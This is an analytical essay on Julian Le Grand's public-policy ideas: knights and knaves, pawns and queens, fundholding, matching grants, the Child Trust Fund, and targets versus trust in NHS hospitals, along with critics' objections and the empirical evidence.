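Successful fundholders kept their surpluses, but health authorities often covered the losses of those that overspent. Eric Illsley, another Labour MP, complained about a practice in his constituency that had underspent by £300,000 over several years and put the money into its own buildings. It had then overspent by £80,000, which he said the health authority would have to pay. Frank Dobson, the Health Secretary, replied that the money would come out of the practice's future budget. This is only one MP's account, but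 Dusheiko and colleagues cite earlier research that found few serious sanctions for overspending.

The most politically damaging complaint was that fundholding had created a two-tier service. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1997), Dobson said that patients of practices outside the scheme waited longer for hospital treatment in two-thirds of health authorities. In the remaining third, fundholders' patients waited longer. Robin Corbett, a Birmingham MP, described constituents who faced a wait of at least nine months, while fundholders' patients waited at most six.

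The average difference was much smaller than that. Dusheiko, Gravelle and Jacobs (2004), in *The effect of practice budgets on patient waiting times*, allowed for the fact that practices had chosen to join and estimated that fundholding shortened waits for the operations it covered by 4 to 7 days, or 4.1 to 6.6 per cent. Waits for planned operations outside the budget were about 2 days shorter. Most patients outside the scheme lost less than "two-tier" suggests, but gaps in particular places can be much larger than the average, so Corbett's constituents may have been right about Birmingham.

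John Maples, for the Conservatives, asked why Dobson did not give every practice the same powers instead. That would have removed the unfairness between practices, but probably also some of the advantage, since patients can't all move ahead of each other in a queue. Dobson ordered health authorities to set common waiting-time standards for all patients from April 1998. The government abolished fundholding a year later, but ministers brought back a form of it in 2005. A policy can suit both knights and knaves and still favour some patients over others, so this kind of unfairness doesn't show that the scheme misjudged doctors' motives.

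### One pound for each pound

In his proposals for old age, Le Grand extended the argument from doctors to elderly people, their relatives and taxpayers. Britain's means test for long-term care in the mid-1990s required people to run down their assets to a certain level before the state would pay. Le Grand objected that this seemed to punish people for saving and encouraged them to hide or give away what they had. Legally requiring adults to support their parents would have extended the means test to the children, giving them the same reason to hide their assets.

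Le Grand preferred a partnership between the state and the family. The state would guarantee everyone in need a basic level of care, then add £1 for every £1 that they or their relatives spent on care above that level, up to a limit. The grant would appeal to people who wanted better care for themselves and to people who wanted to help a parent or a friend. He thought that using public money would also appeal to a more collective altruism.

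In the following invented example, basic care costs £300 a week, and three people can afford to contribute different amounts.

| Own contribution | State pays, means test | Care received | State pays, matching | Care received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £300 | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| £50 | £250 | £300 | £350 | £400 |
| £100 | £200 | £300 | £400 | £500 |

Under the means test, someone who hides £100 a week keeps the money and gets the same care. Under matching, she keeps the £100 but loses £200 worth of care, so a knave who wants the care has a reason to pay. The table also shows a drawback of matching: the person who can contribute £100 receives twice as much public money as under the means test, while the person who can contribute nothing gains nothing. Le Grand conceded that matching gives more to those who contribute more and would probably be less progressive than a means test. His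 cap on the total grant would limit the gap but not close it.

Matching might also allow some knavery. A family could pay a daughter £100 a week to look after her mother, collect a matching £100 from the state and then secretly take back its own £100. To prevent this, officials would have to check that the care was real, though they would not need to search for hidden savings.

Le Grand's case was stronger for pensions, because matching would replace tax relief, which favours the rich even more than matching does. In 1995 a person who paid income tax at 40 per cent gave up £60 of take-home pay to put £100 into a pension, and a person who paid at 25 per cent gave up £75. In effect the state added 67p to each £1 from the richer saver and 33p to each £1 from the other, and it gave nothing to people who paid no tax. A single matching rate would add the same amount to every pound saved. Le Grand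 reckoned that the tax reliefs cost about half as much as the state pension, so the government could pay for matching by redirecting that money.

Britain has tried matching on a smaller scale to encourage people with low incomes to save. HM Treasury's *Saving Gateway* (2007) describes two pilots of a special savings account. The first started in 2002 with about 1,500 people, who could save up to £25 a month and £375 in total. The government doubled whatever they saved. The number who saved regularly quadrupled, and 41 per cent were still saving at least three months after the pilot ended.

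A bigger pilot, from 2005 to 2007, covered about 22,000 accounts and varied the terms. The government added £1 for every £1, £2 or £5 saved, with monthly limits of £25, £50 or £125. The Treasury called the results overwhelmingly positive and concluded that it didn't need to match savings pound for pound. A smaller match wastes less money on people who would have saved anyway.

The full evaluation, Emmerson, Tetlow and Wakefield's *Final evaluation of the Saving Gateway 2 pilot*, was less favourable. It used survey data on account holders, people who turned down the offer and a control group. According to the Money and Pensions Service's summary, *Final evaluation of saving gateway 2 pilot*, people who opened an account were more likely to hold savings and to have added to them recently, but their net worth (what they owned minus what they owed) was no higher than that of similar people without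 an account.

This pattern would appear if savers moved money from another account or borrowed more while they saved. In the first pilot, anyone with £375 in the bank could have doubled it by moving it into the new account in monthly instalments. Most account holders appeared to be making new savings, and they spent about £10 a month less on eating out. The sums were also small compared with the value of a house or a car, so a survey of net worth could easily miss a real gain of a few hundred pounds. The pilot therefore does not establish how much of the match went to people who had only moved their money.

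It does support Le Grand's concession about who benefits. Only 17 per cent of the people who received the offer took it up, and they tended to have higher incomes, more education and more existing savings than those who declined. Yet the account had a bigger effect on the saving of the poorer people who did join, so matching seems to have changed their behaviour.

The government planned to launch the Saving Gateway nationally in July 2010, but the new Chancellor, George Osborne, scrapped it a month earlier because he thought the country could not afford it. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, described its successor, Help to Save, as a rebranded and slightly altered version. Since 2018 Help to Save has allowed people in low-paid work who claim certain benefits to save up to £50 a month for four years. The government adds 50p for each £1, so someone who saves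 the maximum of £2,400 receives a further £1,200.

How the bonus is calculated matters to anyone with an uncertain income. The government pays the first half after two years, based on the saver's highest balance. The second half depends on how far the highest balance in the last two years exceeds the earlier one. Suppose a woman saves £1,200 in two years, collects her £600 bonus and then has to empty the account to replace a boiler. At £50 a month she can save only another £1,200 before the account closes, which is no more than her earlier balance, so she gets no second bonus. This rule prevents people from earning the bonus twice on the same money, but it also penalises those who use their savings for an emergency.

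McGrady, Rennie and Snook (2025), in *Synthesis report*, evaluated Help to Save for the tax authority, using interviews and a survey of almost 1,000 users and 699 eligible people without an account. Among users, 42 per cent said they were saving more than before the scheme began, compared with 11 per cent of non-users. That comparison probably overstates the scheme's effect, since people who plan to save are more likely to open an account. Among users whose accounts had closed, 30 per cent were saving less often than before they opened them.

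Take-up was low again, mainly because people had not heard of the scheme. But 56 per cent of those who opened an account and never used it said they could not afford to save. One told the researchers, "It is not a case of deciding not to save – it is impossible." A matching grant gives people a reason to save, which can work with a knight or a knave who has £50 to spare but not with someone who has nothing left after the rent.

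Long-term care in England still relies on a means test. *A 'national care service'* (Pye, 2026) reported in late September that councils pay some or all of the cost for people with savings below £23,250. The value of a person's home counts only if they are moving into a care home. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, wants to make adult social care free for everyone, as the NHS is. Free care would remove the reason to hide assets, as Le Grand wanted, and would not disadvantage people who cannot afford to contribute, as matching would. But it would also give up the private contributions that Le Grand thought an adequate service needed, and would depend more on taxpayers' willingness to pay for other people's care.

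### Services that their staff control

A public service mutual is an independent organisation that staff form when they leave the public sector. They have significant control over it, and the government pays it to provide the service they provided before. Community nurses, for example, might leave an NHS trust and sell their services back to the NHS. British governments have encouraged mutuals since 2008. In *The Public Service Mutual*, Le Grand and Roberts (2018) argued that mutuals can motivate staff better than a state bureaucracy, a firm with outside shareholders or a conventional non-profit organisation.

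They argue that ownership gives self-interested and altruistic employees alike a reason to make the service succeed. They also argue that giving professionals control over their work increases their autonomy, which psychological theory links to greater energy and persistence. The care home owners likewise wanted above all to run their homes in their own way. A nurse in a mutual who finds a quicker way to plan home visits can help decide how to use the time saved, whereas in a bureaucracy a distant manager might cut her team's budget.

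Le Grand and Roberts accepted that mutuals have weaknesses. Cautious employees may prefer a secure public job, and decisions that everyone has to discuss can be slow. The organisation's interests may also differ from those of its users. For instance, nurses who own their service might vote against weekend visits. Le Grand and Roberts therefore thought that mutuals might still need competition or government regulation to keep them serving the public.

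Sharing a surplus among many people also weakens the incentive to save money, a problem similar to the one that affected practices outside fundholding. If one nurse saves £1,000 in a mutual that divides its surplus equally among ten people, her share is £100. In a mutual of 500 people, it is £2. A knave in a large mutual therefore has little reason to save money unless colleagues watch one another or take pride in the organisation's results. A knight's motive does not weaken with size, because her patients gain the same benefit however many colleagues she has.

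The case for mutuals is so far mostly theoretical. Le Grand and Roberts drew on economics and psychology and did not compare patients' outcomes in mutuals with those elsewhere. Such a comparison could mislead anyway, because staff who choose to leave the public sector together may be unusually committed, just as fundholders were unusual before they joined. GP partnerships offer some indirect evidence, since their partners own the business and sell services to the NHS. Fundholding showed that such owners respond when they can keep a surplus, but that they may do so in ways their patients dislike.

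### Gains that come only with the service

Where these policies worked, people gained by providing a useful service and could not easily gain without providing it. A GP who wants a more valuable surgery has to build the new consulting room and keep it open to NHS patients for a minimum period. Gain and service were less closely linked in fundholding, because a practice could also produce a surplus by inflating its budget beforehand or refusing a referral that a patient needed. The link was weaker still in the Saving Gateway, where a saver could earn the match by moving money from one account to another. The schemes differed less in how strongly they appealed to knaves than in how much a knave could gain without doing anything useful.

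## Pawns and queens: the case for giving users choice

Under fundholding, a woman who needed a new hip generally went to a hospital that had a contract with her GP. She was still a pawn, who takes what the service gives, rather than a queen, who has power over it. The terms come from the weakest and most powerful pieces in chess.

Some of Le Grand's readers defined pawns and queens differently. Progressive Britain's *Pawn star* (2004) described pawns as "submissive, ignorant and self-sacrificing". In Risse's *Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into “Queens”?* (2005), pawns are passive victims of circumstances who cannot make responsible choices, and queens are responsible for their own fates. These definitions mix a person's character with her position. A retired judge on a hospital trolley may be neither submissive nor ignorant, but she is a pawn if nobody asks her what she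 wants.

The distinction between pawns and queens also differs from the one between knights and knaves because "queen" describes what Le Grand thought policy should make of users, while "knight" and "knave" describe the motives people already have. Evidence that most patients are passive would not refute him, since they may be passive only because they have no choices. His conclusion needs a premise about what is good for people, and in 2003 he argued for it on the grounds of liberty, the well-being of individual users and the effect on the community.

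### Liberty, well-being and the community

In his 2011 article on quasi-markets, Le Grand set out the argument from liberty, which is that the freedom to choose a child's school or one's own doctor is good in itself. A state monopoly that denies this freedom is therefore worse in that respect, however good its schools and doctors are.

For readers who do not value choice for its own sake, Le Grand drew on the political theorist Albert Weale's principle of equal autonomy. Under this principle, everyone is entitled to respect as "deliberative and purposive agents" who can form their own projects, and governments must create or preserve the conditions for this. Le Grand thought offering a choice of provider was clearly part of that respect.

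Choosing a provider may be only a small part of autonomy. A violinist with a damaged hand needs a good operation much more than a choice of four hospitals, and a monopoly that operated sooner and better would do more for her projects. Choice also does not give everyone equal autonomy if only confident people know how to use it.

In his argument from well-being, Le Grand used the self-determination theory of the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. They distinguish autonomous actions, which people do because they find them interesting, enjoyable or important, from controlled actions, which people do because of rules, rewards, penalties or pressure from others. People whose actions are controlled may be just as strongly motivated as people who act autonomously, but they generally perform less well and get less satisfaction. Le Grand inferred that users who choose their provider will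 probably be happier than users assigned to one by an official or a professional.

But having options does not make an action autonomous. Deci and Ryan count family pressure as a form of control, so a mother who picks a school because her own parents insist on it is not acting autonomously. A patient who asks her GP to pick the hospital because she trusts him and has other things to think about may well be acting autonomously. The theory therefore supports letting people decline choice as well as offering it to them.

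The psychologist Barry Schwartz raised a more direct objection. His experiments with consumer goods suggested that people often find having many options unsatisfying and demotivating, and each extra option is another to regret not choosing. Le Grand replied that a reasonable amount of choice probably makes most people better off, though he accepted that this was an empirical question. He also cited surveys in Britain, the United States, New Zealand and Finland, in which most social groups wanted a choice of schools and hospitals, with the largest majorities among the least powerful groups.

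The surveys are evidence against the view that choice matters only to the middle classes, but they don't refute Schwartz's argument, since people may want options that they later regret having. The choices in Schwartz's experiments also differ from those in public services. A patient choosing among three hospitals has far fewer options than a shopper, but more to regret if she chooses badly.

The effect on the community depends on competition, since a school that improves to keep its pupils also helps the children who would have stayed anyway. Le Grand also thought the power to leave would be shared more equally than the power to complain, which favours the articulate. A monopoly can also favour the rich, because where a child's address determines her school, well-off parents buy houses near the good ones. Le Grand also cited the philosopher Rutger Claassen, who drew on the economist Amartya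 Sen to argue that having choices helps people develop their capacity for agency. If so, some users who choose badly at first will improve with practice.

### Where choice should stop

Le Grand accepted in 2003 that users may be badly informed or weak-willed, that they may overuse a service, and that their choices may harm other people. Users can be badly informed even when governments publish plenty of information. Leigh, in his review, imagined two schools. Pupils at the first average 80 per cent in both the Year 3 and Year 5 tests, while pupils at the second average 50 per cent in Year 3 and 75 per cent in Year 5. The second school is probably doing more for its pupils, but a parent who sees only the Year 5 results will prefer the first. Leigh wanted governments to publish the gain between tests as well as the scores, and said this went further than Le Grand did.

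Overuse arises because the user does not pay. A patient with a sore knee may reasonably ask for a scan that is worth £20 to her and costs the NHS £200. This problem comes from letting her decide whether to have a scan, not from letting her choose the hospital. Harm to others limits choice in private life too, as when a traveller with an infectious disease wants to leave home. Under these limits, users can choose between providers but have no unlimited claim on treatment or money.

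### Risse's objections

Risse doubted that citizens of a welfare state could or should become queens. He argued that people who pay jointly for a service must be pawns in some respects. Each has to pay whether she likes the service or not, and has to accept common rules about what it provides. A taxpayer who wants the NHS to cover acupuncture but not fertility treatment cannot take her share of the budget and spend it that way.

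Le Grand had already conceded most of this by rejecting unlimited choice, so the disagreement is partly about how much power someone needs to count as a "queen". But although he called for a proper balance, he gave no general rule for which decisions a government should leave to users and which it should make for everyone, and neither liberty nor autonomy provides one.

Risse also pointed out that what is best for one user may not be best when all users choose it. Suppose a good hospital treats 20 patients a week and has 80 waiting, while patients at its neighbour wait ten weeks. If one patient switches, she will wait only four weeks. If 200 switch at once, the last of them will wait fourteen weeks, longer than if they had all stayed.

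A quasi-market partly solves this problem because the 200 patients bring money with them, which the good hospital can use to hire more surgeons. In 2011 Le Grand listed the conditions for this: users must have alternatives, new providers must be able to enter, and failing ones must leave. His answer does not work for services whose value depends on other people not having them. For example, a school that parents love for being small cannot admit every child whose parents want a place and still stay small. Le Grand can reply only that a monopoly also has to ration places, and may do so through house prices.

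The most damaging objection is that the two halves of Le Grand's book work against each other. Patients have reason to want power over their doctors if the doctors might be knaves. But robust policies are supposed to make doctors serve patients well whatever their motives. Risse argued that once these policies succeed, the doctors' expertise counts for more and the case for treating patients as queens weakens. A patient who can rely on her surgeon to act in her interest has little reason to overrule someone who knows far more about hip surgery than she does.

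One reply is that choice is sometimes what makes a policy robust. If a hospital treats patients well because they could go elsewhere, taking away that choice on the grounds that the hospital behaves well would remove the reason for its good behaviour. This argument supports choice in a quasi-market, but not where something else makes the policy robust, such as a grant for improving a surgery or a payment that stops at the right amount of care.

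Le Grand (2018) gives a better reply in *Future Imperfect*, which separates people's ends, their own conception of a good life, from the means they use to pursue them. Evidence can show that someone has chosen poor means, but not that her ends are mistaken. Doctors are experts on means. Suppose a singer has throat cancer, and one treatment offers a better chance of survival while another offers a better chance of keeping her voice. Her surgeon can tell her the odds, but not how much singing matters to her. Even a perfect knight may guess wrongly about what people want, like the proprietor of the *Architectural Review* who was sure what housing people needed.

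This reply would hold however much doctors' motives improved, but it supports giving patients a say in their treatment, which is different from what most choice policies offer. A choice of hospital will give the singer the say she needs only if hospitals differ in what they offer or in how well their staff listen.

Risse's last objection was that if the argument for choice rests on efficiency, empowerment adds no separate reason for it. A government that favours choice only because competition improves hospitals would have no reason to prefer it if inspections improved them just as much.

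Le Grand's 2011 article offers an answer to Risse's objection by treating freedom as good apart from its results. If two systems were otherwise equally good, he would prefer the one that let patients choose. But he never said whether he would give up any quality for choice, or how much, and he concluded that the comparison depended largely on evidence about consequences, mostly for users. In practice, his argument seems to rest mostly on efficiency, so the objection stands for anyone who has to choose between a slightly better monopoly and a slightly worse market.

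### Saving for someone else's old age

Many governments make people save for a pension, though treating users as queens seems to mean letting a woman of 25 spend her wages instead. To defend compulsion, Le Grand drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These links are a matter of degree and usually weaken over the decades. If few of them connect the woman of 25 with the woman of 75, her failure to save looks more like harm to someone else than a choice about her own life, and even firm believers in liberty allow the state to prevent harm to others.

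Risse thought this left Le Grand with a dilemma, which can be stated by asking whether the two women are the same person. If they are, the state is overruling a competent adult about her own affairs and so treating her as a pawn. If they are not, the state is making one person pay for another's retirement, and it needs to explain why this young woman should pay rather than taxpayers in general. The second answer also makes it incoherent to hold a queen responsible for her own fate, since the fate in question is someone else's, and it implies that prudent savers are knights, because they are saving for another person.

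Le Grand's 2018 article does not mention Risse, but it contains an answer on each side. In the first, the woman is one person and the intervention is paternalistic. Following his work with Bill New, Le Grand defined paternalism as addressing a failure of someone's judgement for her own good. His example is Jane, an 18-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes. He assumed that she wants her whole life to go well and knows smoking is risky. She may still find it almost impossible to imagine being 65 and seriously ill, so she misjudges how bad it would be. By hindering her, the government serves an end she already has.

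A young worker may likewise fail to imagine being old and poor. But Le Grand did not treat every lack of concern for the future as a mistake. If Jane understands what is coming and simply gives it less weight, he saw no reason for the government to call her preference wrong. He also wanted interventions to restrict autonomy as little as possible, and preferred a tax or a smoking licence to a ban. Applied to pensions, this reasoning supports enrolling workers automatically and letting them opt out. It does not justify forcing everyone to save, because some of those who opt out will understand what they are doing.

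Le Grand's other answer was to treat Present Jane and Future Jane as separate people who would strike a bargain if they could meet. Since they cannot, the government negotiates for Future Jane. Present Jane would not give up smoking for nothing, so the government might borrow money to pay her to stop and recover it later through a tax on Future Jane. Le Grand argued that this is not paternalism, because its purpose is to correct a market failure between two parties, not to benefit Present Jane.

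The bargain makes sense for smoking, because Future Jane's health may be worth much more to her than the payment, but it does not work for pensions. Suppose that £100 saved now would grow to £200 by the time Jane retires, and that Present Jane cares nothing about Future Jane. Present Jane will demand £100 in compensation for saving £100. If the government borrows the money to pay her at the same rate the pension earns, Future Jane will have a pension of £200 and a debt of £200.

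The government could drop the compensation and make Present Jane save, just as it makes a factory stop polluting a river without paying it. But it would then be taking money from one person to support another, which was the original dilemma. Le Grand's texts contain a decent case for nudging people into pensions, but no reply to Risse that justifies forcing one on a well-informed person who does not want it.

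### Ten thousand pounds at eighteen

Unlike compulsory saving, which takes a decision away from users, Le Grand's proposed capital grant would give them a large one. From 1989 he argued that the state should give every citizen £10,000 at 18 and pay for it by taxing inheritances. Le Grand (2020) writes in *A Springboard for New Citizens* that Thomas Paine had earlier wanted to give everyone £15 at 21, also out of a tax on inheritances. In 1999 the American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed $80,000 for everyone who reached 21 with a high school diploma and no criminal record.

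Le Grand had two main reasons for supporting a grant. First, wealth in Britain is very unequal. In 2016 the richest tenth owned 45 per cent of it and the poorest three-tenths owned 2 per cent. Second, he believed in an "asset effect", by which owning something changes how people live. In British studies that followed people from childhood, those who had assets at 23 had better health and had spent more time in full-time work by 33, even after researchers allowed for income, class and personality. He thought that assets might make people more independent and better able to act for themselves, as well as help them start a business or buy a home. If so, a grant would help people become queens as well as treat them as queens.

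The studies are weaker evidence than Le Grand suggested. A 23-year-old with savings may have been unusually careful or had unusually helpful parents, and measures of income, class and personality are unlikely to capture all of that. Someone who has saved £1,000 may also differ from someone who has just been given it. Leigh feared that grants would instead reduce work, because people who receive money may take fewer jobs and miss out on experience. He also thought that grants spent on housing would push up house prices, and that better student loans were the obvious remedy for young people who could not afford to study.

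Le Grand changed his mind about how freely recipients should be able to spend the grant. Leigh reports that in his 2003 book Le Grand proposed limiting it to education, a house, a business or a pension, mainly to win public support, though he admitted that people could easily turn it into cash. By 2021, in *The case for Universal Basic Capital*, he called such conditions illiberal. He argued that the state subsidises young people's education without telling them how to use it, and that somebody could start a business to get the grant and close it the next day.

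That left what he called the splurge problem, that an 18-year-old might spend all the money on drugs or a trip to the Bahamas. His solution came from Alfred Doolittle, the dustman in Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*, who asks for £5 to spend on a spree and turns down £10 because so much money would make him prudent. Le Grand concluded that a grant should be large enough to make people careful with it. A fictional character is weak evidence for this, and whether a grant is large enough depends on what it will buy. British prices more than doubled between 1989 and 2021, but the figure for the grant was still £10,000.

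### What happened to the Child Trust Fund

The Labour government adopted a smaller version of the idea. The think tank IPPR had proposed a "baby bond", a grant at birth that would grow until the child came of age, and this became the Child Trust Fund. Each child born from September 2002 received a voucher for £250, or £500 if the family was poor, and was due the same amount again at age seven. Relatives could add up to £1,200 a year. Nobody could withdraw the money until the child turned 18, when the child could spend it on anything.

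About three-quarters of parents opened an account, and the government opened one for each of the remaining children, so the fund reached every eligible child. In this respect it worked for passive families as well as active ones, much as a robust policy works for knaves as well as knights.

The coalition government elected in 2010 cut the payments within months and ended them in January 2011. Hardly anyone protested. Le Grand thought this was because the sums were small and the losers were unborn babies, whose parents lost no money of their own. In his words, support for the fund had been "a mile wide and an inch deep". He concluded that a grant should be large and arrive at 18, ideally on a public "Citizen's Day" when young people also gain the vote, so that abolishing it would cause an obvious loss.

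A large grant would also be a much bigger target for a chancellor looking for savings. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023), the government paid £2.0 billion into 6.3 million accounts, or about £320 each. Giving the same children £10,000 at 18 would have cost £63 billion.

Le Grand also understated how much the accounts could be worth. He reckoned the two £250 payments plus £24 a month from relatives, the average he gave for the early years, would grow to around £1,480 by age 18 at 2 per cent interest. But £24 a month for eighteen years is more than £5,000 before interest, and the total would be about £6,900. Few children can have received that much, since the Ministry of Justice's *Child Trust Fund injustice to end under Government plans* (2026) puts the average account at £2,600. Most families either saved much less or stopped when the government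 did. For the minority who kept saving, the fund produced close to the sum Le Grand thought could change a life. It also left children with generous relatives further ahead, which may be why Leigh took him to oppose letting parents add to the grant.

Many young people have never collected the money. Of about 320,000 who turned 18 between September 2020 and early April 2021, 145,000 had not claimed their accounts by the end of that period. Some had turned 18 only days earlier, but about 827,000 matured accounts were still unclaimed in April 2026, according to official figures reported in *How to find a Child Trust Fund* (Yurday, 2026). If births were spread evenly over the scheme, that is roughly one matured account in five. HMRC, the tax authority, has put the average unclaimed account at £2,242.

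Opening accounts automatically protected children whose parents did nothing, but nobody arranged for the money to reach young adults who didn't claim it. The banks and other firms that hold the accounts can keep charging for them. The National Audit Office estimated that these firms could be earning up to £100 million a year in total, or about £16 an account. A firm run by knaves therefore has no reason to look very hard for customers who have forgotten their accounts.

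No one yet knows whether the fund changed how its owners live. The National Audit Office found gaps in the official data from 2012 to 2020 and called for a new evaluation of the fund's effect on saving.

The United States has since adopted a similar scheme, "Trump accounts", which Le Grand (2026) compared with the British fund in *Spreading wealth across the generations*. The federal government gives $1,000 to each child born from 2025 to 2028. The money must go into funds that track American shares, and after 18 it comes under the tax rules for retirement accounts. Poor children get no extra federal payment, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. A child whose parents pay in the maximum will have at least $90,000 in deposits by 18, compared with $1,000 for a child whose parents cannot add anything.

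The British scheme also made no provision for young adults who lack the mental capacity to manage money at 18. The Ministry of Justice estimates that there are between 63,000 and 126,000 of them. To get access to the money, their parents have had to apply to the Court of Protection, which oversees the affairs of such adults. Applying can be expensive compared with the £2,600 in a typical account. In November 2026 the government announced legislation to let parents and carers go directly to the firm that holds the money. It has not yet decided who may do this or what evidence they must produce. Most will be parents who want the money for their child, but the rules will also have to stop relatives who want it for themselves.

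## Trust, targets, voice and choice

Choice is one of four ways of running a public service that Le Grand compared in 2010. A government can also trust the professionals, set them targets and inspect them (which he called mistrust), or rely on users to complain and take part in decisions (which he called voice). Each model relies on providers and users being of a certain kind, and goes wrong in its own way when they are not.

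### What each model takes for granted

Under trust, the government gives a hospital its budget and lets the staff decide how to spend it. This works if the staff are knights who also know what patients need. Patients can be pawns because they don't have to make any choices. If some of the staff are knaves, nothing makes them work harder, and Bevan and Scott (2019), in *A new economics of public services*, argue that trust can even reward them. A government that assumes everybody is already doing their best will take a long waiting list as a sign that the hospital needs more money. A surgeon who spends his afternoons playing golf can then bring in a bigger budget by making the list longer, and the colleagues who cover for him see that he is rewarded for it.

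Under mistrust, the government tells the hospital what to achieve, checks whether it has done so and punishes the managers if it hasn't. This assumes that managers fear for their jobs or reputations, and that officials know what to measure. Patients can still be pawns, since officials decide for them what matters. If the staff are knights, they may resent the checking and care less about their work. If they are knaves, they will meet the target in whatever way is easiest, including altering the figures.

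Voice covers complaints, surveys, seats on a school's governing body and letters to an MP. It needs users who will speak up and providers who care about what they hear. A knight who learns that her patient was in pain will want to do something about it, but a knave can apologise and change nothing unless the complaint threatens something he values. Users who are pawns don't speak up, so the provider may assume they are satisfied.

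Choice with competition gives knaves a financial reason to please users, and knights also need the money to keep helping people. This works only if users are willing to switch and have another provider to go to, and if providers believe that losing users will hurt them. A hospital that ministers would never let close has less to fear from losing patients than a shop has from losing customers.

### Leaving and complaining

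The economist Albert Hirschman named two of these mechanisms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving a firm, a school or a political party that has got worse, and voice means staying and trying to improve it. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Hirschman had been puzzled by the Nigerian state railway, which kept losing freight to lorries without improving. He concluded that exit had failed because the government would cover the railway's losses, so its managers did not much mind losing customers. Voice had failed because the customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to lorries.

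The same could happen to a school. Suppose 20 of its 200 pupils have parents who know how to complain effectively. If those 20 pupils leave, the school loses a tenth of its income and every parent who knows how to complain effectively. The remaining pupils may benefit if the lost income worries the head teacher, but if the council makes up the shortfall, they are worse off than if nobody had been able to leave.

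Le Grand nevertheless thought exit was fairer than voice. To complain successfully, a parent needs confidence, free time and some idea of whom to write to, and it helps to talk like the person handling the complaint. Middle-class parents have more of these advantages. A parent can move her child without having to win an argument. With a fixed price per pupil, the school loses as much money when a cleaner's child leaves as when a barrister's does. A head teacher who knows that either parent can move their child also has more reason to listen to the cleaner.

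Critics reply that leaving also takes resources. A parent without a car may have only one school within reach, and a parent who works nights may never get to an open day. Popular schools also have more applicants than places. Bevan and Scott cite research that found good English schools had been choosing parents through cream-skimming, which means selecting the pupils who are easiest to teach. Studies of school choice in New Zealand found more segregation between richer and poorer pupils.

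These findings weaken Le Grand's claim about schools more than his claim about hospitals, because parents care who their child's classmates are, while few cataract patients mind who else is being treated. Users are equally able to exit only if the government helps with transport and information and stops providers from picking their users. But well-off parents can also escape a monopoly, so a fair comparison is between two unequal systems. Admissions rules may matter more than whether the government calls the result a market.

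### Waiting times in England, Wales and Scotland

Devolution in 1999 made it possible to compare trust with mistrust as ways of running hospitals. England and Wales had run their health services in much the same way until Wales gained its own government. After a winter crisis in 1999/2000, the English government stopped relying on trust, while Wales continued to trust its hospitals. From 2000 to 2005 the English government published annual star ratings for hospitals, based mainly on waiting-time targets. In 2000/01 twelve acute hospitals received no stars, and the government sacked six of their chief executives.

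England and Wales both gave their hospitals a lot of extra money in these years. England cut the longest permitted wait between a GP's referral and admission for planned treatment from 104 weeks in 2001/02 to 39 weeks in 2005/06, and its hospitals met the limit. Welsh hospitals missed a target of 156 weeks in 2005/06. England had reached 18 weeks by 2008, but by then the government was also reintroducing competition, so this later improvement is weaker evidence for the effect of targets alone.

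Ambulance services showed a similar pattern. England and Wales both wanted crews to reach 75 per cent of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. England met this target only after it began giving ambulance services star ratings. Wales kept missing it, and the authorities there set easier interim targets of 65 per cent, then 60, then 65 again.

In *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had not adopted the English regime of ratings and sackings. They also compared English hospitals under more pressure to cut waits with those under less, to check whether money explained the difference between the countries. They found that the targets had shortened waits without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care, and that patients were no less healthy when they left hospital.

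Some providers did cheat. In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Bevan and Christopher Hood collected examples from official inquiries. Nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. At an eye hospital in Bristol, staff met the target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people were thought to have lost some of their sight as a result.

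Bevan and Scott consider gaming on this scale limited, and say that if nobody tries to cheat, providers are probably not taking the target seriously. They quote the American researchers Steven Kelman and John Friedman, who argued that the right comparison is with how the service would have performed without any measurement. On that basis England did better, since a Welsh patient could wait three years for an operation even where no figures were falsified. But a few people can suffer badly even when the average is good, and the Bristol patients lost more than the people ahead of them gained.

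The worst scandal of the period was at Mid-Staffordshire, a hospital trust that drastically cut its number of nurses and gave appalling care from 2006. Some scholars blame the targets for waiting times and finance. Bevan blames a change in inspection. Inspectors had previously spent a week in each trust, but the government now wanted one system for NHS hospitals and thousands of independent hospitals and clinics. The new regulator therefore relied on routine data and, for NHS trusts, self-assessments. In 2006/07 it listed Mid-Staffordshire among the four most improved trusts of its kind. The explanations are compatible, because the targets could have given managers a reason to cut nursing while the lack of visits let them get away with it.

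A surgeon may do her best for every patient she sees and still have a three-year queue, because managing the queue is nobody's job in particular. The Welsh waiting lists therefore do not show that Welsh doctors were knaves. Trust can fail even among knights if no individual knight thinks of the problem as her own. The English targets made managing the queue the chief executive's job.

### Shame, praise and the sack

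Bevan and Scott conclude more broadly that reputation motivates public servants more effectively than money does. Bevan had helped to design the systems they assessed in England, and Scott those in New Zealand, so neither was neutral. It is also impossible to tell from the English evidence how much of the improvement came from shame and how much from fear of unemployment, because a chief executive whose hospital got no stars had an even chance of losing his job.

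They also cite a comparison of schools by Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth. Wales stopped publishing league tables of exam results after devolution, and its results then fell behind England's by about as much as one would expect if class sizes had grown by more than a quarter. Schools in the best quarter were largely unaffected, so the pupils affected were mostly in weaker or poorer schools. But Bevan and Scott themselves say that Wales was also moving from competition between schools to collaboration at about this time, which may explain part of the decline.

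New Zealand tried praise instead. In 2012 its government chose ten problems, such as assaults on children and reoffending, that earlier efforts had failed to solve and no department could solve alone. It set a five-year target for each and held small groups of departments jointly responsible. Progress reports included stories about people the services had helped and mentioned the public servants involved, a practice Bevan and Scott call "naming and faming". Officials competed to have their stories chosen.

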